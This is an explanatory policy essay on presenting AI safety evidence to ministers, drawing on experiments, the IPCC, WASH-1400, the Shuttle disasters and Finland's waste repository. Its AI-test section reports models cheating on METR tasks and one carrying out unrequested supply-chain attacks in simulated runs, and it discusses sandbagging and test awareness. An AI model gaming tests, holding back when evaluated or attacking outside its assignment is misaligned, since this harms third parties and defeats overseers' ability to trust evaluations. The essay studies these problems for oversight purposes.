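*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) reports a 2021 experiment that tested two ways of presenting evidence to 191 US federal employees, many of them senior. Each employee read about six invented programmes and gave the highest price at which each would be worth funding. The descriptions stated how many people the programme reached, what it achieved for them and how long the effect lasted. The product of these three figures is the programme's total impact.

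The employees paid only about twice as much for programmes with ten times the impact. If they had valued programmes strictly by impact, they would have paid ten times as much. The elasticity was 0.33, meaning a 1% rise in impact raised the price by about 0.33%. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, the government's own account of the experiment, gives a plausible range of 0.21 to 0.45.

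One aid showed two versions of the same programme side by side. This raised the elasticity by 0.26, so employees would pay almost four times as much for ten times the impact. The other aid was a calculator that converted each price into a yearly cost per person helped. It raised the elasticity by 0.20, although employees could have worked out that cost themselves. Both aids worked mainly by making people value weak programmes less.

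Employees who had used an aid did no better when they judged later programmes without one, so a government that wants ministers to judge better has to use a good format every time. With the paired layout, employees picked out the strongest version of a programme but hardly distinguished between the weaker ones.

A minister usually sees one AI system at a time, the condition in which the federal employees did worst. Her officials could show her the new system beside the last one she approved, or a full release beside a release to selected customers. The Office of Evaluation Sciences similarly suggests that officials making budget decisions consider several programmes on the same day.

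The calculator would be riskier to copy. It worked because the researchers told people to treat the numbers as true, but for a frontier system many of the numbers are guesses. A single figure for expected harm would make the minister more responsive to those guesses, and it might also make her more confident. In the experiment, 46% of employees felt more certain with the calculator and only 13% felt less certain.

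Toma and Bell measured whether prices followed impact, which is not quite the same as whether people decided well, since an employee might have good reasons to fund a small programme generously. Still, the aids changed the answers without adding any facts, so at least part of the problem was that the arithmetic was hard.

### Boxes and tables in medicine

Researchers have tested short summaries more thoroughly in medicine. A drug facts box is a small table showing what happened to people who took a drug and to people who did not. In two randomised trials published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch sent American adults real drug advertisements, half with the usual page of small print and half with a facts box instead.

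In the trial on heartburn, 70% of those with the box recognised that one drug worked much better than the other, compared with 8% of those with the small print. Asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of those with the box chose the better one, compared with 31% of those with the small print. In the trial on heart disease, 72% of those with the box gave the correct benefit of a cholesterol drug, compared with 9% of those without it. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit, often by a factor of ten or more. These effects are very large, though the small print was a weak comparison.

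Doctors and guideline writers use a similar format, the summary-of-findings table, which is part of GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. Each row covers one outcome, such as strokes, and gives the risk with and without treatment, the number of people studied and how certain the evidence is, from high to very low. Sarah Rosenbaum and colleagues tested the tables in 2010 on people attending a meeting of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. On one question about the results, 93% of those with a table answered correctly, compared with 44% of those without. Those with a table found the key information in about 90 seconds, while the others took about four minutes. The trial was small, and its participants already knew how to read medical evidence.

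Some compact formats are hard to understand. Brick and Freeman's *Communicating evidence in icons and summary formats for policymakers* examines the icons that several fields use to show officials how well a policy works and how good the evidence is. An earlier version, *Communicating evidence for policy makers in icons and tables*, reports that they tested the graphics without labels on 252 members of the British public and 452 users of the What Works Centres, which summarise research for public services. Often fewer than half understood what a graphic meant. For example, a minister could think a row of five padlocks meant to show strong evidence was about security.

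The trial closest to AI safety concerns health advice from chatbots. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) divided 500 people into five groups. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four first read a set of cards about specific risks. Some sets focused on health, and some explained why chatbots go wrong. Everyone then looked at sample conversations and answered questions about trust.

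The cards lowered trust in AI for health information. About two thirds of the disclaimer group trusted it more than the average card reader did. But card readers as a whole were no surer than before about when to rely on AI. Those who already knew more about AI became surer, while those who dislike analytical thinking became less sure.

Zhou and colleagues measured how sure people felt but not whether they were right. Someone who becomes less sure after reading about a real risk may have learned something. Still, the result is a warning for writers of safety summaries, because a list of doubts can leave a minister wary of every AI system without helping her decide about the one she is considering. She also needs to know what each doubt means for her decision.

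### How far this applies to ministers

Some evidence suggests that ministers would respond to layout as other people do. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias among policymakers, aid staff, researchers and paid online workers. Toma and Bell repeated their own experiment with 500 members of the American public. Without the aids, the public's elasticity was 0.21, compared with 0.33 for officials, a gap that could be due to chance. The same aids helped both groups.

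The content of the summaries is a bigger obstacle than officials' ability to understand them. A drug facts box can be short because researchers have counted what happened to thousands of patients. The people who ran the heartburn trial knew which drug was better, so they could tell whether participants chose correctly. Nobody has a comparable count for frontier AI, and a list of assumptions mostly describes what people have not been able to measure. Officials' decisions are also harder to assess, because a minister who approves a system that causes no harm may have judged well or been lucky.

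Ministers also read summaries in different circumstances from patients. A patient with heartburn chooses for herself and bears the result, whereas colleagues, voters and companies press a minister to choose a particular way, which makes motivated reasoning more likely. But a minister can question the person who wrote the summary, which a survey volunteer cannot do.

The trials are therefore good evidence that a clear table helps people find and understand the information in it, but much weaker evidence that it would lead to better decisions about AI. A government could test this cheaply by giving some officials the usual briefing on an invented AI system and others a one-page table, then asking both groups the four questions that test understanding.

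### Who chooses the words

The people who write a summary choose which assumptions to include and how to describe them, and those who want a particular decision tend to choose wording that favours it. Policymakers Lab's *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* describes an experiment by the economists Michael Thaler, Mattie Toma and Victor Yaneng Wang on how experts report research to policymakers. Experts who wanted to persuade policymakers that a programme worked were more likely to use vague language than precise numbers. The researchers attribute this to people's discomfort with lying, since an expert can exaggerate a small effect by calling it "substantial" without giving a false number.

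A developer that wants approval is in the same position as these experts. A reader could reduce the problem by insisting on numbers, or at least ranges, wherever a claim allows them. She could also have someone other than the developer write the summary, much as in medicine, where the people who fill in a GRADE table usually don't make the drug.

Readers' preferences also affect what a summary includes. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, found that users of summary graphics particularly wanted to know how well a policy worked and how good the evidence was. Policymakers also wanted to know the financial costs and negative consequences. If a safety summary leaves out the cost of delay, a minister will therefore look for it elsewhere, probably from the developer.

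### What governments removed in Berlin

Governments sometimes control the wording of summaries. The IPCC publishes reports of well over a thousand pages, each with a Summary for Policymakers of about thirty. Scientists draft the summary, governments comment in writing, and delegates then meet the scientists for about a week. The chair puts the text on a screen one sentence at a time, and the meeting moves on only when no government objects. Small groups work on the disputed passages. Governments accept the full report without going through it line by line, and the scientists can refuse a change to the summary that contradicts it.

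In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on reducing emissions. The draft contained graphs showing emissions by country income group. Emissions from upper-middle-income countries, which include China, had grown fastest. Several governments objected to the grouping, partly because they would soon negotiate the treaty that became the Paris Agreement and did not want an income category to suggest who should cut emissions. The delegates removed the graphs from the summary but left them in the longer technical version.

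The section on international cooperation also shrank. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter behind it, complained in an open letter that removing everything uncomfortable for any government had meant deleting almost 75% of the text. He wrote that one or two countries could get a sentence removed, and suggested retitling the document "Summary by Policymakers". He did not accuse the delegates of misconduct, since they were looking after their countries' interests.

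Other participants were more sympathetic. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, argued in *Science* that the governments were raising a real issue, because no way of grouping countries is politically neutral. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the work, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers who set out the possible routes and governments to navigators who choose between them. Defenders of the procedure also point out that a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dismiss the science later.

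Both sides have a point. Governments in Berlin did not insert false statements, and the scientists' veto makes that difficult, but it doesn't stop governments from deleting true ones. A climate negotiator can find the missing graphs in the technical version, and her country probably has people who can read it. A delegate with no AI experts at home would be much less likely to find an assumption that other governments had removed.

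### A report that governments did not approve

Bengio and colleagues followed a different procedure for the *International AI Safety Report* 2026, which they wrote for governments that had asked for it at a summit in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. Researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, commented later. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, had final responsibility. Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the secretariat.

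Governments could not delete paragraphs under this procedure, but they don't have to endorse them. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A minister who dislikes a finding can call it the opinion of some academics, which would be harder if her own delegate had agreed to the sentence.

The report is also meant for general policy. It makes no recommendations and covers the whole field, so a delegate could not use it to decide on a particular system. For example, the executive summary lists three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030 (slowing down, continuing at the current rate and accelerating dramatically) but does not give the odds of each. That is honest about a hard question, but a decision-maker facing a release date needs something narrower.

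### A summary for a joint laboratory's owners

Delegates to a joint laboratory, such as the one that seven European states and the Commission are setting up, would need a summary before each major decision. If they approved it line by line, a state that wanted an early release could hold up the text until an awkward assumption was removed. The list would still look complete, so a delegate who had missed the meeting couldn't tell that anything was missing. Line-by-line approval would also be slow. The IPCC spends years on each report, whereas a training run may need a decision within weeks.

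An independent reviewer could write the summary alone, as Bengio and colleagues did. Delegates then could not remove awkward assumptions, and they could not simply ignore the summary because they would have to vote on the system. But they might distrust a text they had no say in, especially if most of the reviewer's staff came from one or two of the larger states.

The states could split the work instead. Before any particular system was at stake, delegates would agree on the summary's columns, the number ranges behind words like "unlikely", and what counts as serious harm, which is a political choice. The reviewer would then fill in the form for each system. A delegate could ask for a clearer sentence or add a reservation under her country's name, but she could not delete anything. The developer could add a short reply. If the reviewer and the developer disagreed about a probability, the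 page would show both figures.

Under this arrangement, the reviewer would have a lot of influence over what delegates worry about, and could be wrong. Delegates would have agreed to the form but not the findings, so they would be freer to dispute the findings afterwards than governments are with an IPCC summary. These drawbacks seem less serious than a missing assumption. The founding states also use several languages, which is another reason to prefer numbers, since "under 10%" will keep its meaning in translation and "unlikely" may not.

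### A specimen summary

The sample below applies this to the cyber inability case, using Goemans and colleagues' template for the assumptions. Each row gives the consequence of an assumption beside the check, because readers tend to ignore a description of method alone. The sample also compares the system with an earlier one, states the downsides of waiting and uses no icons. No one has tested it on officials.

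*Author's illustration. The system, the figures and the checks are invented.*

Request: the developer wants to sell access to its new system over the internet. It would keep the system on its own computers.

The claim is that selling access to the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the system cannot raise a beginner to the level of an apprentice with one to three years' experience.

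Main evidence: the system solved 11 of 40 practice break-ins. Apprentices solved 18 on average. The last system you approved solved 6.

The reviewer judges that there is a 5 to 15% chance that the claim is wrong. Our knowledge is weak, mainly because nobody can yet check assumption 2 properly. The developer puts the chance at 1 to 5%.

| Key assumption | Who checked it | What happens to the claim if it is false | What sign would show it failing |
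|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The testers got the best out of the system | The reviewer tried for three weeks and got it to solve 13 | The claim fails, because the system may match an apprentice | Anyone gets it to solve 18 or more |
| 2. The system did not hold back during tests | Only the developer | The claim fails, because the scores no longer show what the system can do | It does much better on real work than on similar tests |
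| 3. The practice break-ins resemble real ones | The national cybersecurity agency, for office networks but not for power or water plants | The claim holds for office networks only | A beginner uses the system to break into a plant |
| 4. The developer tested the easiest dangerous attacks | The agency compared the developer's list with its own secret one and found no gaps | The claim fails for any attack missing from the list | The police report an attack of a kind not on the list |
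| 5. Beginners will not attack in much larger numbers | Nobody | The claim may fail even if no attacker becomes more skilled | Simple attacks rise sharply after release |
| 6. The developer can spot a new kind of attack and switch the system off within seven days | The reviewer watched one drill, which took four days | Harm could spread before anyone acts | A drill or a real shutdown takes more than seven days |

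Your options:

- approve the request;
- approve sales to vetted companies only;
- wait six weeks while the agency tests assumption 3 on plant systems, at a cost to the economy of about £30 million;
- refuse.

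## Where does simplification hide the uncertainties that matter most?

A one-page summary has to leave out almost everything, and most omissions do no harm. A minister can judge a system without knowing the margin of error on every test score. Leaving out a doubt that would have changed her decision is harmful because she usually cannot tell that it is missing. This has happened in nuclear power, in spaceflight and in the run-up to a war, and readers were missing something different each time.

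### One chance in five billion

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set out to calculate how likely a serious reactor accident was. No commercial reactor had ever melted down, so the odds couldn't be estimated from past accidents. A team directed by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen used fault trees. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as molten fuel, and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Anyone who knows how often each part fails can then calculate the odds of the disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the study, which engineers usually call WASH-1400, in October 1975. According to NRC historian Thomas Wellock in *The Reactor Safety Study*, the officials who began the work wanted to convince the public that accidents were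 very unlikely.

A table in the executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) compared an American's yearly chance of dying in various kinds of accident. The chance was 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million for lightning, and 1 in 5 billion for accidents at 100 nuclear plants. The table gave no margins of error. In notes under the graphs on the previous page, the team estimated that the probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five, and the numbers of deaths by a factor of four. A footnote explained that the graphs counted only people who died soon after an accident. The text mentioned later cancers but described them as hard to detect among ordinary ones.

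Members of Congress had misgivings, especially about the summary, and the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but were certain that the margins of error were too narrow. They could not say by how much, or even whether the estimate for a meltdown was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had too little data and no good way to calculate common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems at once. The reviewers also found that the public and policymakers read the summary far more than any other part, and that it gave too little emphasis to uncertainties the full report had already underestimated.

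By the reviewers' count, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record made a rate much above 1 in 100 per reactor per year unlikely, but it was too short to confirm the study's estimate of about 1 in 20,000. Anyone who believed that estimate was trusting the calculation.

In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send out further copies only with the reviewers' report. Lewis had told the commissioners that the document was not a summary, and he believed it was written as a public statement that reactors were safe. But by then the comparison with everyday dangers had been circulating for over three years, and the commission's own press release had helped to spread it.

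The headline figure also drew attention away from the study's most useful findings. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks of cooling water and mistakes by operators as important causes of a meltdown. Both played a part two months later, when an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules took too little account of these findings. The figure of 1 in 5 billion could only reassure politicians, but knowing the most likely causes would have let them ask what the regulator was doing about them.

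### Four estimates for one set of engines

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the high figures and the managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

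Past launches did little to support the managers' view. Solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on *Challenger*, had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A minister could put the same question to a developer that rates its risk as very low.

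The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines were just as far apart.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

A briefing could have given any one of these four estimates as the probability of engine failure, and the reader would not have guessed that the other three existed. The Marshall engineers reported to the managers, whose figure was more than 300 times lower than theirs. Feynman suggested that managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to protect NASA's funding, or may have believed their own number because they hardly communicated with their engineers. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, a rate much closer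 to the engineers' estimate.

NASA officials also misused a reassuring technical term. On an earlier flight, hot gas eroded a rubber seal in a rocket joint to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a seal failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a crack appears a third of the way through a beam. The bridge still stands, but its designers did not intend any cracks, so it has no safety factor at all. The claim would have misled a decision-maker who knew the term from bridges.

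### The last line of a slide

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of another Shuttle, *Columbia*, and hit its wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, calibrated on pieces of about 3 cubic inches. They estimated the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times larger. Later analysis reduced that ratio to 400.

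The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced the slide the engineers used to present this. Its title included the claim that test data "indicates conservatism", and the two volumes appeared only in the last line. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, thought an accurate title would have described the models as irrelevant. He also found "significant" or "significantly" five times on the slide, with meanings ranging from barely detectable to deadly for the whole crew.

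The engineers cut their briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. It then became a three-minute item at a meeting of the managers in charge of the flight. Other engineers' worried emails never reached the managers. Managers had also refused a request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have shown it. The board pointed out that this reversed the proper burden of proof. *Columbia* broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

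The slide gave both numbers, so anyone who read to the end could see the mismatch in size. But a reader with three minutes needed the consequence stated, for example: "We have never tested this model on anything nearly this large, so we do not know how bad the damage is." The engineers themselves had chosen a comforting title, so the simplification had started before any manager handled the material.

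NASA had been making its labels milder for some time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how officials first gave the rocket joint on *Challenger* the highest danger category, then moved it to a lower one, and marked the problem closed a month before launch. Officials had counted large foam losses as anomalies, but they classed the one in October 2002 as an "action" item. In both cases, engineers still did not know why the problem kept happening. A politician who saw only the labels would have thought things were improving.

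### "Sporadic and patchy"

In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, described its information on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as "sporadic and patchy". In September the government published a dossier on those weapons. In the foreword the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. The day the dossier was published, he told MPs that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The House of Commons voted for war in March 2003, and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

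Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) compared the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons with the secret assessments behind it. The review concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence, but not beyond them. It considered it a serious weakness that the dossier did not clearly include the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about its thin evidence, because readers could think the evidence much firmer than it was. The dossier also reported that Iraqi forces could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The review concluded that this should not have appeared without an explanation of which weapons the report was believed to mean. Intelligence officers took it to mean battlefield weapons, but some newspapers presented it as a threat to British bases in Cyprus.

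Ministers had the assessments containing the warnings, while MPs and the public had only the dossier. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, the prime minister's quote in the November 2026 press release left out the doubt expressed in the AI Security Institute's letter. Governments may also have to keep evidence about AI secret, but they can still tell legislators how strong it is, because calling it "patchy" does not reveal a source.

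### AI test results

METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 it gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours. In working time, that is about a day and a half, nearly two weeks, or more than six and a half weeks. The model had cheated on some of the tests, and the estimate falls if METR counts those attempts as failures and rises if it counts them as successes.

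Whichever number an official picks for a briefing will look like a measurement. If a law required a licence above 40 hours, the system would need one under two of the scorings but not the third. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are outside the range of its tests, just as the foam was outside the range of Crater. A minister might learn more from why the numbers differ than from any one of them. They could not differ so much unless cheating was common enough to matter, and it is concerning in itself that a model cheats when it can.

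The required success rate also matters, since completing a task half the time is a low bar for most jobs. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents in early 2026 could reliably complete tasks that would take a programmer only about half an hour. A developer could quote the half hour and a campaigner the 270 hours, and neither would be saying anything false.

A test result for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could easily lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the model's risk. The AI Security Institute tested it before release and found that in 29.2% of runs it carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other organisations rely on. According to The Next Web, nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. The tests were simulated, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

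Without those conditions, a minister would think that Astra attacks strangers in nearly a third of the jobs people give it. But she might also wrongly dismiss the result as artificial once she hears them. The test measured what the model tends to do when nothing stops it, and safeguards are sometimes missing in practice, as Anthropic's were for eleven months on its contractors' platforms. The comparison with an earlier model is probably more reliable than the percentage. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs under the same test, so the tendency seems to have grown. She would also want to know the number of runs, since 29.2% could mean 7 out of 24 or 292 out of 1,000, and the smaller sample would give a less certain estimate.

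A developer can also leave out a danger by the way it frames its claim. If it asks for permission to release a system, it will argue that release is safe, and that argument may not cover the months in which its own staff use the system, often with fewer restrictions than customers have. Even a perfect case for release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The graphs in WASH-1400 had a similar gap, because they left out cancer deaths that would occur years later. A minister who refuses a release may believe she has removed the danger when the laboratory is still using the system every day.

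Test awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is the hardest of these problems to summarise. Most uncertainties make a figure somewhat too high or too low, and more testing narrows the range. But if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, all the results may be wrong in the same direction, and more tests of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more precise. This is a common-cause failure, like a fire that disables several safety systems. A test score's margin of error cannot include it, so the reviewer has to state it separately, in words.

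Tests that cannot rule out a danger can still be a reason to act. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. A summary that reported only "no proof of danger" would have left out the reason for those safeguards.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

When an expert calculates the odds of a disaster, those odds are conditional on her argument being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that the argument may fail because its theory is flawed, its model of the problem is wrong, or its calculation contains a mistake. They distinguish this from uncertainty about which model or numbers to use, since an expert can allow for that uncertainty and still be wrong. In 1954, for example, the designers of the American bomb test Castle Bravo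 assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. It did react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as predicted.

The total risk therefore has two parts:

total risk = (risk if the argument is right × chance that it is right) + (risk if the argument is wrong × chance that it is wrong)

Suppose a developer calculates a 1 in a million chance that its system causes a catastrophe. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious error, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if it did. The possibility of error then adds 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 100, or 10 in a million. The total risk is about 11 in a million, eleven times what the developer calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

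Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is very generous for a field as young as AI safety. The table shows the results for higher chances of error, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if right × chance it is right | Risk if wrong × chance it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 in a million | 10 in a million | About 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 in a million | 100 in a million | About 101 in a million |
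| 1 in 10 | 0.9 in a million | 1,000 in a million | About 1,001 in a million |

In the last row, a minister who hears "one in a million" is actually accepting a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Better calculations would hardly help her. Even in the first row, if the developer refined its estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million. She would gain far more from limiting the damage in case the argument is wrong, for example by starting with a small release that the developer can reverse. If this cut the risk when the argument is wrong from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the first row's total would fall to about 2 in a million.

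She could also reduce the chance of error by having people who want to find mistakes check the argument. Feynman found a good example inside NASA, where an independent group treated the Shuttle's programmers as adversaries and tested their software as a customer would. The group took any late error very seriously, and had found only about six in all the years of programming.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case, because some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper on how courts should treat such fears, quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. No human argument is that reliable. Suppose there were a one in a billion chance of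 a relevant mistake in the argument and, if so, a one in a billion chance of disaster. The chance of disaster from that source alone would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is tiny but still ten thousand billion billion times larger than the quoted figure. The collider may well have been perfectly safe, but we could not tell how safe from that figure.

One objection to the formula is that its inputs are guesses. Nobody can measure how often arguments fail because of undiscovered mistakes, and any estimate rests on another argument that might be wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the warnings before *Challenger* with those about AI, responds to a similar complaint by arguing that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement, and that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is an option that needs a probability too. This is a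 good reason to use the guesses, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The formula is more useful for finding out which of its four inputs matters most than for producing a result to quote in Parliament.

Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging: a stranger can demand any action by threatening a large enough disaster, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the problem does not arise because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But a minister may be judging a single system, and the odds for that system may be very small even if the odds for the technology as a whole are not. A better safeguard is to require a reason for the level of risk assumed when a safety argument fails. For example, inspectors who find a mistake in the safety case for a toaster still have no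 reason to expect a catastrophe.

Arguments that a system is dangerous can also be wrong, but such errors change the risk estimate much less. A reviewer might put the risk at 1 in 10, with a 1 in 10 chance that her argument is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 9 in 100, close to her estimate. Errors in the argument matter most when someone claims that the risk is very low.

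### Long documents hide things too

Giving decision-makers the full evidence does not necessarily solve this problem. Lewis and colleagues criticised the full WASH-1400 report almost as severely as its summary. They called it "inscrutable" and found its detailed calculations very difficult to follow, which had made it hard for other experts to check. The NRC said in its press release that the team had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments, but the reviewers found that the team had ignored or evaded some of the best ones.

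NASA had plenty of detail about the Shuttle's hazards before the loss of *Columbia*. Its list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards. It had classed 4,222 of them as failures that could destroy the Shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, which let it fly without removing them. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Shuttle's heat protection was on the list, and NASA had a hazard report about debris, but its managers never questioned that report at the review for the Shuttle flight before *Columbia*'s last.

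A legislator given a list of 5,396 entries is no better informed than one given a misleading slide, and she may feel safer because the list looks thorough. The long document is still necessary, because without it the Lewis group would have had nothing to check. It protects a decision-maker when someone competent reads it for her and is free to report what is wrong with it. The NRC attached the critics' report to every copy of the summary, which at least gave readers both documents together. However, few politicians would read a second technical report to find out whether to believe the first, so the summary itself has to include the main objections.

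### What a summary has to keep

A doubt belongs in the summary if the decision would change depending on how the doubt turned out, and if the reader could not guess from the rest of the page that it existed. Most statistical detail fails this test. If a system scores 11 or 13 on an exercise where the danger mark is 18, the difference can go in an annex. Five things nearly always pass:

- **The range of estimates, and who gave which.** If the developer's figure is 1 in 10,000 and the reviewer's is 1 in 300, the minister needs both, because an average would hide the dispute that she has to resolve.
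- **How the test conditions differed from real use.** The writer should add what follows from the difference, such as "this result does not apply to power stations".
- **What the estimate leaves out.** For an AI system this often means use inside the laboratory, or harm that would appear only after the period the developer studied.
- **Where the evidence came from and how strong it is.** "Only the developer has tested this" is short enough for any summary.
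- **What happens if the argument is wrong.** The reader needs a rough chance of that, how bad the result could be, and whether anyone could still stop it.

If a summary has room for only one of these uncertainties, the right choice depends on the decision. When a system is close to a legal limit, the range of estimates matters most, because the choice of figure determines which side of the limit the system falls on. When a developer claims a very small risk or wants to publish a model's weights, the consequences of a wrong argument should come first. The specimen summary of the cyber case gives a 5 to 15% chance that the claim is wrong. It would also need to cover how much damage a beginner could do in that case, and how the developer's own staff will use the system if the minister refuses the request.

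## How do other high-hazard regulators put a technical case before politicians?

Parliaments usually write the law and leave decisions about individual reactors, aircraft or medicines to a specialist regulator. Politicians have kept a few decisions for themselves, mostly because the hazard would outlast everyone voting on it or because nobody had built anything similar before. These are the nearest precedents for a minister who has to approve a frontier AI system. Politicians in Finland, Sweden and the United States have decided where to bury nuclear waste, and US rules reserve decisions on the riskiest nuclear-powered space launches for the president.

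### Finland: good enough for the next step

Used fuel from a nuclear reactor stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Under a 1987 Finnish law, a company that wants to build a repository for it must first obtain a "decision in principle" that the project is in the overall interest of society. Before the government can make that decision, the local municipality must agree and STUK, the nuclear safety regulator, must provide a preliminary safety appraisal. Parliament can then accept or reject the decision but not amend it.

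Posiva, a company owned by Finland's two nuclear power producers, applied in May 1999 to seal the fuel in copper canisters, pack them in clay and bury them at least 400 metres down in the bedrock at Olkiluoto, on the west coast. The government had fixed the safety limit two months earlier, so nobody could adjust it to suit the application. For at least several thousand years, the people most exposed could receive no more than 0.1 millisieverts of radiation a year from the repository, roughly a twenty-fifth of the world average dose from natural sources.

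*Posiva's application for a decision in principle concerning a disposal facility* (Ruokola, 2000) sets out STUK's advice, which starts with a four-page statement, followed by a technical appraisal of about 25 pages and the joint opinion of ten international experts. The statement's headings are whole sentences that give STUK's conclusions, so a minister who read only the headings would still learn what the regulator thought. One of these conclusions is that more research is needed before Posiva can apply for a construction licence. STUK gave its main doubt its own heading, unlike the engineers who prepared the slide about *Columbia*'s foam.

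STUK wrote that Posiva had not yet demonstrated safety with the certainty that a construction licence would require. It named four weak areas: how to manufacture the canisters, how long the canisters and clay would last, what the rock was like, and the methods of the safety assessment. STUK nevertheless concluded that a decision in principle was justified. It had judged whether the evidence was strong enough for the step politicians were about to take, which would only allow Posiva to dig a research tunnel and study the site for about ten years.

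For that step, the law required the government only to ascertain that no factors had come to light suggesting that the facility could not be built safely. Greenblatt admitted that risk reports have a similar weakness, since a company that hasn't looked hard will have found few such factors. Such a weak test was reasonable in Finland because no fuel would go underground for decades. A government that applied the same test to publishing a model's weights could not correct a mistake at a later stage.

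The four pages left out parts of STUK's appraisal. Posiva had calculated that one leaking canister would expose nearby people to less than a hundred-thousandth of the yearly limit. In the appraisal, STUK objected that Posiva had paid too little attention to failures that cause one another, such as corrosion inside a leaking canister that then damages the clay around it. Such a chain of failures could raise the dose to between a thousandth and a hundredth of the limit for each canister. The appraisal also describes an earth movement after a future ice age that breaks tens of canisters and exposes people to about 2 millisieverts a year, twenty times the limit. STUK judged the chance of this to be small but said any estimate of it was highly uncertain. Finnish rules let STUK multiply the dose from an unlikely event by the event's probability, and on that basis the plan stayed below the limit.

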